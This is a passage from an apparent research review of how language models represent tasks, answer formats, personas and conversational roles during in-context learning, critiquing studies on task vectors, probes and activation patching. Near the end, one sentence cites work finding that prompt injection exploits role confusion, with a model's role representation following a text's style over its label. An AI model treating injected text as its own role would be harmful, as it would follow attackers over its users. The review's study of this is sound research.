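| Upper case to lower case | 100 | 99 |
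| Whichever case is opposite | 100 | 55 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 |
| French to English | 82 | 70 |
| Whichever language is opposite | 54 | 35 |
| Antonyms | 83 | 73 |

The letter task gives the clearest result. The vector usually led to the right letter, but the choice between upper and lower case was close to chance. The translation result is harder to interpret because the model struggled with the two-way task even when it had demonstrations. Antonyms also go both ways ("sad" is the opposite of "happy" and vice versa), but the vector worked fairly well for them. Dong and colleagues connect this to the exception for reversed signs, which would require opposite words to have roughly opposite vectors.

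This limits Hendel and colleagues' conclusion that a model compresses its demonstrations into a single vector. When Llama-7B swaps the case of a letter perfectly, it must be using something the vector leaves out. It might, for example, look back at the demonstrations that start in the same case as the new letter. Swapping case is also a standard operation in programming, so the model may well have learned it in training. As with translation in the Qwen3 models, the vector's failure is better evidence of how the model carries out the task than of whether the task is new.

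Dong and colleagues inserted a different vector at every arrow of a prompt that still contained demonstrations. On two-way tasks with four demonstrations, this raised Llama-13B's accuracy from 67% to 73%, compared with 70% for a single vector.

Other researchers have built vectors that work better. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) describes methods that learn how to combine the outputs of attention heads and where to insert the result. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) argue that accuracy alone is a poor measure of a vector's quality, because a good vector should reproduce all the probabilities the model gives with demonstrations. They use regression to predict how demonstrations would change the final hidden state for each new input. Across eight classification benchmarks, this improved average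 accuracy by 9.2% over existing methods. The method is a good way to save computation, but its vector depends on the input, so it may carry part of the answer as well as the task. This makes it weaker evidence about what the model itself represents.

### How task vectors emerge in training

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on regression problems with 16 input numbers, of which only four affected the output. There were four possible sets of relevant inputs. If a network can identify which set a prompt uses, it can solve the problem from about four examples; otherwise it may need as many as 16.

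Early in training, the hidden states for the four sets overlapped, and the network treated all 16 inputs as possibly relevant. Then the hidden states for one set separated from the rest, and the network's error on that set dropped sharply. Later the other three separated too, and their errors fell. The researchers also replaced the hidden states for one set with the average for another. While three of the sets still overlapped, swaps among those three increased the error only slightly, but once all four had separated, any swap increased it. The network learned to distinguish the tasks at the same time as it learned to treat them differently.

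This network combines retrieval and learning within a single prompt. It can recognise the four sets of inputs because they are the same throughout training, but the weights on the relevant inputs are new in every prompt, so it has to work them out from the examples.

Transformers don't always develop compact task vectors by themselves. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that transformers trained on ordinary linear regression could solve it from context, but their task vectors remained noisy. Getting better ones required an additional training procedure.

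In language models, Han and colleagues measured how easily a task could be identified from the hidden state just before the answer. They guessed the task for each hidden state by taking the most common task among its ten nearest neighbours. Across versions of OLMo-7B saved during training, this measure and the model's accuracy rose together, gradually rather than in the sudden jumps seen in the small network.

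Han and colleagues then changed Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. It had two groups of tasks: finding the first word of a given type in a sentence, such as the first noun, and applying a logical operation to two binary numbers. The table shows how often they could identify the task and how often the model answered correctly, in per cent:

| Change | Word types: task identified | Word types: accuracy | Binary numbers: task identified | Binary numbers: accuracy |
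| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68 | 26 | 43 | 26 |
| First ten layers trained further | 95 | 69 | 85 | 90 |
| Last ten layers trained further | 68 | 34 | 43 | 66 |
| More helpful prompt | 97 | 34 | 90 | 57 |

Han and colleagues conclude that a model performs better when it encodes the task better, and the results for the first ten layers support this. But the more helpful prompt made the word-type tasks almost perfectly identifiable and raised accuracy only to 34%. Training the last ten layers more than doubled accuracy on binary numbers without making the tasks any easier to identify. A model can evidently represent a task clearly and still carry it out badly, as they acknowledge.

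Among the logical operations, AND and OR were easy to identify, while XOR (true when exactly one input is true) and its opposite, XNOR, looked much like a control task with random answers. Han and colleagues suggest that models encode AND and OR better because these are more common in training text. A simpler possibility is that the hidden states separate AND and OR from the control by the proportion of ones alone. With random inputs, AND gives a one a quarter of the time and OR three quarters of the time, while XOR and XNOR give a one half the time, as random answers do. This would also explain why NAND and NOR, which are not common words, were among the easiest operations to identify in other models. So the differences aren't good evidence that the model retrieves common tasks and has to learn rare ones.

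### Unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used a less familiar task, addition with answers that are one too high (1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = ?). A model has to add normally and then add one more. The paper found that models use the same mechanism for this extra step as in other tasks, including a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet and addition in base 8. The altered addition is a better candidate for task learning than antonyms or capitals, because the demonstrations call for an unusual combination of steps. But both steps are familiar, and the reuse of one mechanism suggests that the model assembles such tasks from parts it already has.

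Yan and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They took 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, such as English-to-French translation and antonyms, and made variants by applying an unnatural transformation to the input word or the answer. A variant might ask for the French word spelled backwards. They ran the tasks on 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and examined every layer.

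As in the small networks, the task vectors for three familiar tasks formed the corners of a triangle. The hidden states moved towards a familiar task's corner as the prompt included more demonstrations of that task, but stayed nearly at right angles to the plane of the triangle when the demonstrations were of an unnatural variant. The pattern appeared in every model except Gemma-3-4B and was clearest in the middle layers.

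This looks like the separation between retrieval and learning in the small networks, but the evidence is much weaker because it is observational. Yan and colleagues intervened only on the small networks, so the pretrained models may not use the position in the triangle to choose a task, and the directions outside the triangle may not help them with the variants.

The right angle is again weak evidence, because a random direction in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers is nearly perpendicular to any given plane, with only about 0.05% of its squared length in the plane on average. The hidden states for an unnatural variant could lie outside the plane of the triangle because the model is learning a new mapping, because it has failed to work out the task, or because the transformed words are unusual. The hidden states for a familiar task not used to construct the triangle might also lie outside the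 plane.

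## Whether the representation holds the task or the form of the answer

A vector that makes a model turn "cat" into "CAT" might carry the rule "write the word in capitals". It might instead carry only a description of the output, such as "a single word in capitals with no full stop", which later layers use to produce an answer that fits. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because demonstrations of a task also show what its answers look like. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the range of possible outputs, but that this information alone wasn't enough to rebuild the vectors.

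### What a perfect probe can miss

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish the task of writing a word in capitals from the task of counting its letters. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the last demonstration, where the token is either part of a word in capitals or a digit. It can score 100% by recognising digits, without any information about the rule. If one task had longer answers or always ended them with a full stop, the probe could use that difference equally well. Barez and colleagues give the similar example of a probe for parts of speech that may succeed by detecting how common each word is.

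A probe may read the right information even though the model doesn't use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read how deeply brackets were nested, but deleting the directions the probes relied on hardly changed the networks' behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where swapping hidden states changed the count even though probes could read little about it. In the last layer, probes read the count well but swaps had no effect.

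A probe's weights don't reliably show which features affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Removing the features that best matched the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features chosen partly by how active they were.

### Replacing the demonstrations' hidden states

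In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) compared probes with interventions on eight tasks. The model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had to write a word in capitals, give its first letter, repeat it, count its letters, label its sentiment, give its antonym, double a number or continue an alternating pattern. With five demonstrations, it was at least 96% accurate on every task.

A probe at the last token of the demonstrations identified the task perfectly from the fifth layer onwards. It was already 75% accurate after the first layer, compared with 12.5% for guessing. That token normally belongs to an answer, so the probe may have relied heavily on what the answer looked like.

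Cheng and Zhang averaged hidden states over ten prompts for one task and inserted the average at the same position in a prompt for a different task. They counted a transfer when the output was correct for the first task. Replacing the hidden state at the last demonstration token gave 0% transfer in all 28 layers. Setting that state to zero in a middle layer didn't reduce accuracy on the original task either, so the model could evidently do the task using the other demonstrations.

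Replacing the hidden states at every demonstration token worked much better for some pairs of tasks. In the most successful layer, about 30% of the way through the network, hidden states from the capitals task changed the output of a word-repeating prompt for 48 of 50 inputs. Replacing only the answer tokens worked for 47 of 50, and replacing only the input tokens never worked. These are some of the results:

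| Hidden states from | Inserted into | Transfer | Inputs tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals | Repeat the word | 96% | 50 |
| Count the letters | Capitals | 100% | 10 |
| Capitals | Double the number | 100% | 10 |
| Double the number | Capitals | 0% | 10 |
| Capitals | Capitals with a full stop | 0% | 10 |
| Sentiment, "positive" or "negative" | Sentiment, "good" or "bad" | 100% | 20 |

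Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, but their full table averages about 12%. Only seven pairs reached 50%. They conclude that the model stores output templates, such as "one word" or "a word, a separator and a word", rather than abstract tasks. They cite the full-stop result as evidence, but acknowledge that the model might still infer a rule and use the template only to express the answer.

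The letter-counting result is hard to explain with templates alone. A template for a single digit doesn't determine which digit to write, and the words in the capitals task had between four and eight letters. The model gave the right count for all ten. The inserted hidden states must have carried something about counting letters as well as the form of the answer.

The full-stop result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both prompts already demonstrate writing in capitals, so if Cheng and Zhang scored this pair like the others, a transfer would mean only that the model dropped the full stop. Its failure to do so suggests, if anything, that the hidden states didn't carry the format, and doesn't show that they lacked the rule. An extra full stop also shifts the tokens after it, so some hidden states may have landed in the wrong place. Placement matters, since shuffling the positions cut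 transfer from 95% to 55% for the most successful pair.

Another test has the opposite problem. It transferred hidden states from the word-repeating task into a task that repeats a word a given number of times. This worked every time when the number was two, but never when it was three or four. With two repetitions, both tasks have the same answer, so the score would be 100% even if the intervention did nothing.

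The low average partly reflects the choice of tasks. Doubling never transferred to any other task, but none of the others uses numbers as inputs, and a word such as "cat" can't be doubled. When the capitals task was applied to numbers, the model only had to copy them, because capitalising a number leaves it unchanged. Cheng and Zhang suggest that the capitals task has a more general template, but the mismatch between inputs is a simpler explanation.

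### Do the remaining demonstrations explain the failure?

Cheng and Zhang failed to transfer a task from one position, which seems to contradict the successful results with task vectors. The reason may be that researchers usually insert task vectors into prompts without demonstrations, while Cheng and Zhang's prompts still contained demonstrations of another, competing task. This would explain why replacing ten of about 19 answer tokens gave only 10% transfer, while replacing all of them gave 90%.

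But the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues usually determined the output even when the prompt demonstrated a different task. For example, a vector for the "-ing" form of verbs produced that form 95% of the time in prompts that demonstrated the past tense. Competition from the demonstrations therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The position of the intervention probably matters more. Hendel and colleagues overwrote the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Cheng and Zhang tried the last demonstration token, the separator and the first token of the new input, but not the last token of the prompt. Li and colleagues also found that transfer worked mainly from the colon just before the answer. A demonstration token can influence the answer only if later tokens attend to it, and the four other demonstrations may outweigh it. The last token has already combined information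 from all five demonstrations by the middle layers.

Cheng and Zhang found that adding noise to the first token of the new input in the first half of the network reduced accuracy by 53 to 100%. They conclude that this position is necessary for the task. But the position holds at least part of the input word, so the noise could have reduced accuracy by removing information about which word to capitalise.

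### A subspace for the meaning of the answer

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models build abstract representations in context and use them. In the main task, the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must name the thing described. Llama-3.1 70B got about 88% right with 24 demonstrations.

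They looked at the hidden state at the last arrow for many descriptions and searched for a subspace, a limited set of directions, in which the relations between the hidden states stay the same from the middle layers to the late ones. They then tested whether the model uses it:

- Restoration: they corrupted the demonstrations and put back only the subspace's part of the original hidden state. This recovered up to 91% of the lost log probability of the right word when they had corrupted the descriptions, and 88% when they had corrupted the answers. It recovered 98% when they had corrupted the new description instead.
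- Ablation: deleting the subspace's part of the hidden state made the right word more than 2.7 times less probable in the worst-affected layers, but performance didn't collapse. Keeping only that part preserved nearly all of the performance in most layers.
- Transfer between contexts: they measured the difference between the hidden states for two words under one set of demonstrations. They then rotated this difference to fit the subspace from another set and added it to the hidden state there. This strongly shifted the model's preference from one word to the other, even for words they hadn't used to fit the rotation.

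Random subspaces of the same size had much smaller effects in the restoration, ablation and transfer tests, so the results don't come merely from changing that many directions.

The results show that the model uses the subspace, but the subspace may hold the answer instead of the task. Xu and colleagues fitted it to prompts that all posed the same kind of question, after subtracting the average hidden state. This subtraction would remove most of what the prompts had in common, including the task, and leave what distinguishes "moon" from "chair". When they restored this part from an intact prompt with the same description, they may just have put the answer back. The transfer test is good evidence that the model represents meanings similarly under different demonstrations, but those demonstrations all had the same format.

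Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, came closer to isolating the task by using prompts about several relations. In Llama-3-8B, they found a subspace of about 70 directions out of 4,096. Copying this part of the hidden state from intact prompts to corrupted ones restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying everything else restored none. Inserting the part for another relation shifted the model's answers towards that relation. Random subspaces and subspaces from other tasks had little effect. The researchers caution that such interventions can steer a model without finding the directions it normally uses.

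### Working out the answer and choosing the word

A model can represent an answer before it chooses the word for it. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, tested this with a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another:

1. Give the model demonstrations with the labels "true" and "false", followed by a sentence pair for which it answers "true".
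2. Record the hidden state at the last token in one layer.
3. Start a second prompt whose demonstrations use "cat" for true and "dog" for false. End it with a different sentence pair, for which the model answers "dog".
4. Overwrite the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt, in the same layer, with the recorded one.

If the recorded state holds the answer but not its wording, the model should write "cat", which neither prompt produced by itself. In Gemma-7B, overwriting layers 1 to 17 mostly left "dog" unchanged. Overwriting layers 18 to 20 produced the predicted new answer at least 70% of the time for nearly all the label pairs tested. When later layers were overwritten, the model increasingly wrote "true", the word from the first prompt. Three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, showed a similar sequence, as did tests on film reviews and, less cleanly, news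 topics.

The recorded hidden state might have carried only the first sentence pair, which the model then judged again in its later layers while processing the second prompt. To check, Tao and colleagues kept the labels the same but changed the first prompt's task, for instance to deciding whether a text came from government files or fiction. Nothing in the second prompt indicated this task. In all but one condition, the model still gave the correct answer to the first task more often than chance, so it must have done some of that task before the transfer. However, success rates varied more than in the label test.

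This sequence doesn't fit the idea that the hidden states hold only the form of the answer. It also shows why the choice of layer matters. A hidden state from a late layer may contain the finished word, and one from slightly earlier may contain the answer's meaning, but neither necessarily contains a rule that works on another input.

### Comparing new inputs with class averages

In a two-label task, both answers have the same form, so a model can't use form to choose between them. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, used such tasks to investigate what a model takes from its examples. They recorded a model's hidden states for many sentences, chose a direction in the space of those states, and labelled each sentence by which side of the midpoint it fell on along that direction. Labels made this way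 were unlikely to match familiar categories exactly. The model then saw some of the labelled sentences and had to label new ones.

One study compared the answers of eight models with those of six simple learning methods working on the same hidden states. A prototype learner matched the models best. It averages the examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. Suppose, on a number line, class A has examples at 1, 2 and 6, and class B has examples at 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 3 and 8, so a prototype learner puts 5.8 in class B. A learner that copies the label of the nearest example puts it in class A, because the nearest example is 6, which belongs to class A.

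Class averages would be an estimate of the task, because they depend on the examples and apply to new inputs. But Xiong and colleagues compared only outputs and didn't alter the averages inside a model to see whether its answers changed. Other methods also achieved higher accuracy from the same hidden states, so the models didn't make the best use of the available information.

The models learned labels well when the labels followed directions along which the models' hidden states already varied a lot. They did badly when the hidden states varied little along those directions, even after hundreds of examples. This agrees with Gao and Gao's finding that models can attach new labels to distinctions they already make but have trouble with others. Xiong and colleagues also report that accuracy correlated strongly with how well the last layer separated the two classes. This correlation is less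 informative, because the last layer determines the output, so a model that answers correctly has to separate the classes there.

### Tests that separate the rule from the format

A clearer version of the full-stop test would change the rule and the format together. Researchers could take hidden states from demonstrations of capitals with a full stop ("cat → CAT.") and insert them into a prompt that repeats words without one ("dog → dog dog"). For the new input "lamp", each output would have a different meaning:

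| Output | What the hidden states transferred |
| --- | --- |
| LAMP | The rule |
| lamp lamp. | The format |
| LAMP. | Both |
| lamp lamp | Neither |

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms, from English questions, questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

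They then added the antonym vectors to a prompt that gave examples of English antonyms, then of translations into French, and ended with "salty". Without a vector, Llama-3.1 70B favoured the French translation. The vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions shifted the model towards the beginnings of French words for "sweet", so it seems to have conveyed both the relation and the language. The multiple-choice vector mainly made the model write an opening bracket, which is how answers began in that format. But the prompt already contained antonyms and French, so the vectors may only have strengthened what was there.

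Opiełka and colleagues also looked for attention heads whose output was similar for the same relation in all formats. Vectors built from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. But they had little effect in prompts without demonstrations. In all four models, none of the five heads that best represented the relation across formats was among the five with the largest effect on the answer. A model can therefore have an abstract representation of a relation and still rely mostly on a less abstract one to carry out the task.

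The complementary control changes the rule but keeps the format. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA-7B to write 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for shorter ones. It got 78% right with demonstrations. A single task vector gave about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then took the hidden states at all the answer tokens and inserted them into a prompt whose answers were random zeros and ones. Accuracy reached 66%. The random answers had the same form as the correct ones, so the improvement must come from information about how strings map to labels. Like Cheng and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found this information spread over several demonstrations.

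Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used the ABA and ABB patterns, whose answers have the same format, a single word. She gave Gemma 2-2B two words with no demonstrations and copied in the output of 16 attention heads from a prompt with ten demonstrations. When the demonstrations followed ABA, the model repeated the first word 56% of the time, up from 1% without the intervention. When they followed ABB, it repeated the second word 73% of the time, up from 8%. Copying the output of heads outside the circuit had almost no effect.

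The two prompts ended in the same words, so the copied activity could have contained the answer. Wessel therefore also copied activity from prompts with completely different words, using only the heads that predict which role comes next. In Llama 3.1-8B, this worked almost as well as using matching words (36% against 39% for ABA). In the other two models, it produced about half to three quarters of the effect. Neither the format nor a stored answer can explain the Llama result, so it is strong evidence that the activity carries a rule. It is better evidence for retrieval than for learning, since these heads already worked in prompts with no demonstrations. Wessel concludes that the examples only strengthen the input to a mechanism formed during training.

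## Estimates of role: whose text is this?

A prompt contains evidence about who wrote it as well as about any task it demonstrates. If a text begins "We found no significant effect of the dose on survival", the next sentence will probably be cautious and technical. A model can predict this without any demonstrations if it has estimated the writer's role.

"Role" can mean either the character in whose voice a text is written, such as a medical researcher or Sherlock Holmes, or a position in a conversation. Chat software labels each message as coming from the user, from the assistant (the position whose messages the model writes), from a tool such as a web search, or from the system, which gives background instructions. When a user asks for a reply in the voice of Sherlock Holmes, the reply is still labelled as coming from the assistant.

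### Why predicting text rewards inferring its author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued early on that identifying a text's author helps a model predict the text, much as identifying the kind of source does. Authors disagree, so training text as a whole is inconsistent, but most individual documents are fairly consistent. Andreas gives the example of a text that starts to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few authors believe this, but to predict the next words, a model needs some idea of what else such an author would believe.

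Andreas also built a toy encyclopedia to test the argument. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe all the statements in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements by one author and does not state the author's type.

Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. A type A author always picks from set A, while a type O author picks from it half the time, so each statement from set A doubles the odds of type A against type O. After five in a row, the odds are 32 to 1, and the probability that the next statement comes from set A is about 98.5%. A model that ignored the author would put that probability at 50%.

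Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 of these articles. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running state forward. A probe on this state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. If each token is one statement, that is close to the best possible accuracy, because about one article in 48 is by a type O author whose first five statements all come from the same set by chance. Andreas then started the network from the average state for type A articles. Its output matched a type A author 89% of the time, compared with 31% normally.

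The state depends on the evidence and affects the output, so it is plausibly an estimate of the author. But the network had seen all three types in training and only had to recognise them.

Similar evidence comes from real text. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single number in its state predicted with 92% accuracy whether reviewers had rated a film positively or negatively. Setting that number by hand controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

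### Belief in a persona as log odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) made this idea quantitative in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Their prompts contain exchanges in which the user asks "Is the following statement something you would say?" and the assistant answers as a particular persona would, such as someone interested in science or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model then answers the same question about a new statement. Half of the statements call for "yes" and half for "no", so always answering "yes" doesn't help.

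They combined these prompts with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. The vector is the average hidden state for answers that fit the persona minus the average for answers that don't.

In their account, the model's belief in a persona is the probability that it answers as that persona would. They describe this belief by its log odds, the logarithm of the probability of the persona divided by the probability of everything else:

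log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here c is the persona, x is the prompt and N is the number of examples in it. The first term is the shift from steering, where m is the strength of the steering vector and a is its effect per unit of strength. The constant b is the starting log odds, or prior. The last term is the evidence from the examples, which adds to the log odds as the die rolls did. If the examples were equally informative and independent, this evidence would grow in proportion to N. The exponent 1 − α lets later examples count for less, because earlier studies had found that the benefit of extra context diminishes in this way.

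Some invented numbers show how the equation works. Suppose belief in a persona starts at 1%, which is log odds of −4.6, and N statements add 0.5 × N^0.8. Belief reaches one half when the evidence cancels out the starting value:

```
0.5 × N^0.8 = 4.6
N = 9.2^1.25 ≈ 16
```

Steering that adds 2.3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about ten. About 7 statements are then enough to add the remaining 2.3.

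| Statements | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief without steering | 1% | 4% | 12% | 50% | 97% |
| Belief with steering | 9% | 31% | 59% | 91% | 99.7% |

Belief follows an S-shaped curve even though the evidence never accumulates faster. Without steering, the first eight statements add 2.6 to the log odds and raise belief by 11 percentage points. The next eight add only 2.0 but raise belief by 38 points, because a given amount of evidence changes a probability most when the probability is near one half.

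Bigelow and colleagues found these S-shaped curves in Llama-3.1-8B, both as the number of examples grew and as steering became stronger. They fitted the equation's four constants, then compared its predictions with data left out of the fit. The correlation averaged 0.98 across five personas that the model rarely adopts by default. It was 0.87 for personas that the model already tends to adopt, such as those interested in science or music. For sentiment labels with swapped meanings, the correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more examples to follow those labels.

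The figure of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because the left-out data came from the same personas at other steering strengths and the equation describes averages over many prompts. The equation therefore only had to fill gaps in a smooth pattern, which is easier than predicting how the model would respond to a new persona. The S-shape is also weak evidence of Bayesian inference. A language model uses the same S-shaped function to convert the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability, so any steady change in that difference would produce such a curve.

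The additive effect of examples and steering is more informative. The equation predicted how many examples the model would need at each steering strength before belief passed one half, with a correlation of 0.97. But this doesn't establish Bigelow and colleagues' proposal that steering changes the prior, because adding the same amount of fake evidence would give the same total. The additive pattern also broke down when they made steering too strong and the model's answers fell to chance. In one other model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

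### Tracking a persona in the hidden states

Yan and colleagues looked for a persona estimate inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt listed first-person statements from one persona and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They built a task vector for each of three personas (interest in science, agreeableness and psychopathy) from a separate set of statements. As in their dice experiment, they described the hidden state at the end of each prompt as a mixture of the three vectors.

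Over 128 statements, the coefficient on the right persona rose from one third to about 0.95. It ended at 0.90 for agreeableness and 1.04 for interest in science (the fit allowed values above 1). The starting value reflects the method rather than the model, because the three prompts are identical before the first statement and each persona must therefore get an equal share.

The coefficients did rise, but slowly. For psychopathy, the coefficient was 0.50 after 4 statements, 0.60 after 16 and 0.73 after 64. After 16 statements, the three vectors together accounted for only 16% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 72% after 128, so the early coefficients describe only a small part of what the hidden states contain.

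Another experiment makes it doubtful that the coefficient is a posterior. Yan and colleagues wrote prompts of 32 statements that mixed psychopathy with interest in science, and the coefficient on psychopathy rose in nearly a straight line with its share of the statements. Suppose 24 statements fit one persona and 8 fit the other. If one of the two personas wrote the whole list, the surplus of 16 statements should make it almost certain which one did. The coefficient behaved more like an average of what the statements were about. Yan and colleagues point out that a single attention layer could compute such an average, and the pattern was already visible after the first layer. But the model might instead represent one author with both traits, and a graded coefficient would then be appropriate.

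On the yes-or-no questions, the coefficient and the log odds of answering in character had a correlation of 0.92 across prompts of different lengths. Both rise as the prompt gets longer, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Changing the coefficient directly could show whether it affects the log odds.

### A character's beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 facts about a historical figure's life, written as questions and first-person answers that never named the figure. The more facts the prompt contained, the more often the model answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation as that figure would. The name wasn't in the prompt, so the model must have retrieved it from training.

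Sturgeon and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes' scores showed little sign that the model had come to represent the figure's mistaken beliefs as true. However, the scores fell less for false statements that the figure would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, than for false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Shuffled facts from other people's lives didn't reproduce this difference, so it depended on the facts fitting together as one person's life.

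Conversations can have a much larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted argument in which two language models disagree about whether they are conscious. A probe for factual answers gave opposite readings as the two sides took turns. In two other conversations, its readings reversed for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed about the same for basic science questions.

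The probe may have been detecting which answer the speaker was about to give. Lampinen and colleagues saw this problem in an early version of the probe, when its readings reversed after they declared "opposite day" in the prompt. They added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, but the readings still reversed during the conversations. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. This suggests that the model is affected more by speaking as a character than by reading about one.

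It isn't clear why Sturgeon and colleagues found so much less change. One possible reason is that the conversations contained arguments for the same claims that the probe then tested, whereas facts about a person's life are only indirect evidence of what that person believed.

### Position in a conversation

Researchers can study position separately from character by keeping the text the same and changing only its label. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical neutral descriptions, written without first or second person, in an assistant, user or system message and compared the hidden states. The model hadn't necessarily written any of these texts, so the test measures how it treats the assistant position, not whether it can recognise its own style.

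In 13 of 25 open models, the user and system versions were the most similar pair for most of the texts, which left the assistant version as the odd one out. Li and colleagues call this difference a self-index. The other 12 models may still represent all three positions, since the criterion tests only whether the assistant version is the odd one out.

The researchers also asked each model whether "you", the user or the system had written the message. Seven models output "you" clearly more often for assistant messages than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 77% for assistant messages and at most 7% for the rest. All seven were among the 13 models with the mark, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time.

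The other six models had the mark but didn't use it to answer the question. The mark may still have affected them in other ways, since across the 25 models, the more the assistant version stood apart in the last layer, the more the label changed the model's next-token predictions. A model can therefore use information about position for one purpose but not for another.

Li and colleagues then changed the mark in six of the seven models that could answer the question. At each layer, they took the eight directions that best separated assistant from user messages and replaced the assistant message's values along those directions with the values from the user version. All six models then answered "you" at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made the models attribute user messages to themselves more often, though the size of the effect varied widely. After either edit, the models still reported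 the last number in the message and multiplied two numbers correctly at least 93% of the time.

A guessing game tested whether models could use the same information for another purpose. In one message, the writer said they were the setter, the player who holds a secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" and wait for a guess if that message was in the assistant position, and make a guess if it was in the user position. The model was never asked who wrote the message. Some models couldn't play reliably. In each of the nine combinations of model and instructions that did produce reliable play, at least one of the two edits shifted the model's role in the predicted direction, and neither shifted it the other way.

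This is strong evidence that some models use an estimate of conversational position. That estimate can depend on simple formatting. In Qwen3.8-27B, the chat format adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. When the model answered without written reasoning, removing that block lowered its probability of answering "you" for assistant messages from 79% to 10%. The two gpt-oss models depended much less on such formatting.

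*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a model's internal representation of role can follow the style of a text rather than its label.

Position and character also interact. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of speaker in Gemma-3-4B: the default assistant, an assigned persona such as an English teacher, and a character in a story. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a hidden state as a combination of a few active features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. In a middle layer, the assistant shared 44 features with the personas but only 7 with the story characters. Amplifying certain assistant features made the model interrupt a persona to comment on how it would play the part.

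An assigned persona thus seems to be built on top of the assistant rather than replacing it. The contrast with stories is less certain because Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally active in all the settings, including some that the assistant and story characters share.

### Familiar characters and invented ones

The evidence on characters mostly supports retrieval. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that during initial training on text, models learn to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite a direction in the hidden states that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in models that haven't had the later training, where it seems to represent helpful people. They acknowledge that features carried over from initial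 training may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

Tests on unfamiliar characters are harder to find. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to infer characters' personalities from quoted lines alone. The lines contained almost no explicit trait words, and the researchers hadn't used these characters to build their measures of personality. The inferred traits still correlated with the characters' questionnaire profiles, at a median of about 0.40. But the characters, who included Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*, came from published fiction, so the model may have recognised the lines and recalled what people say about the characters.

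An invented character would rule that out, but only if more than her name is new. If an invented woman loves chemistry and hates parties, a model can combine two familiar traits or fall back on the stereotype of a shy scientist. Giving her traits that seldom go together would at least separate her from the stereotype. Her behaviour would give stronger evidence of task learning if it followed a rule that no familiar character follows.

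Suppose she approves of a plan only if it involves an even number of people. The prompt shows her approving when four neighbours share a garden and objecting when three friends rent a boat. The test then uses plans on which ordinary opinion and her rule disagree:

| New plan | Familiar character | Invented character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two burglars rob a museum | Objects | Approves |
| Five nurses open a free clinic | Approves | Objects |

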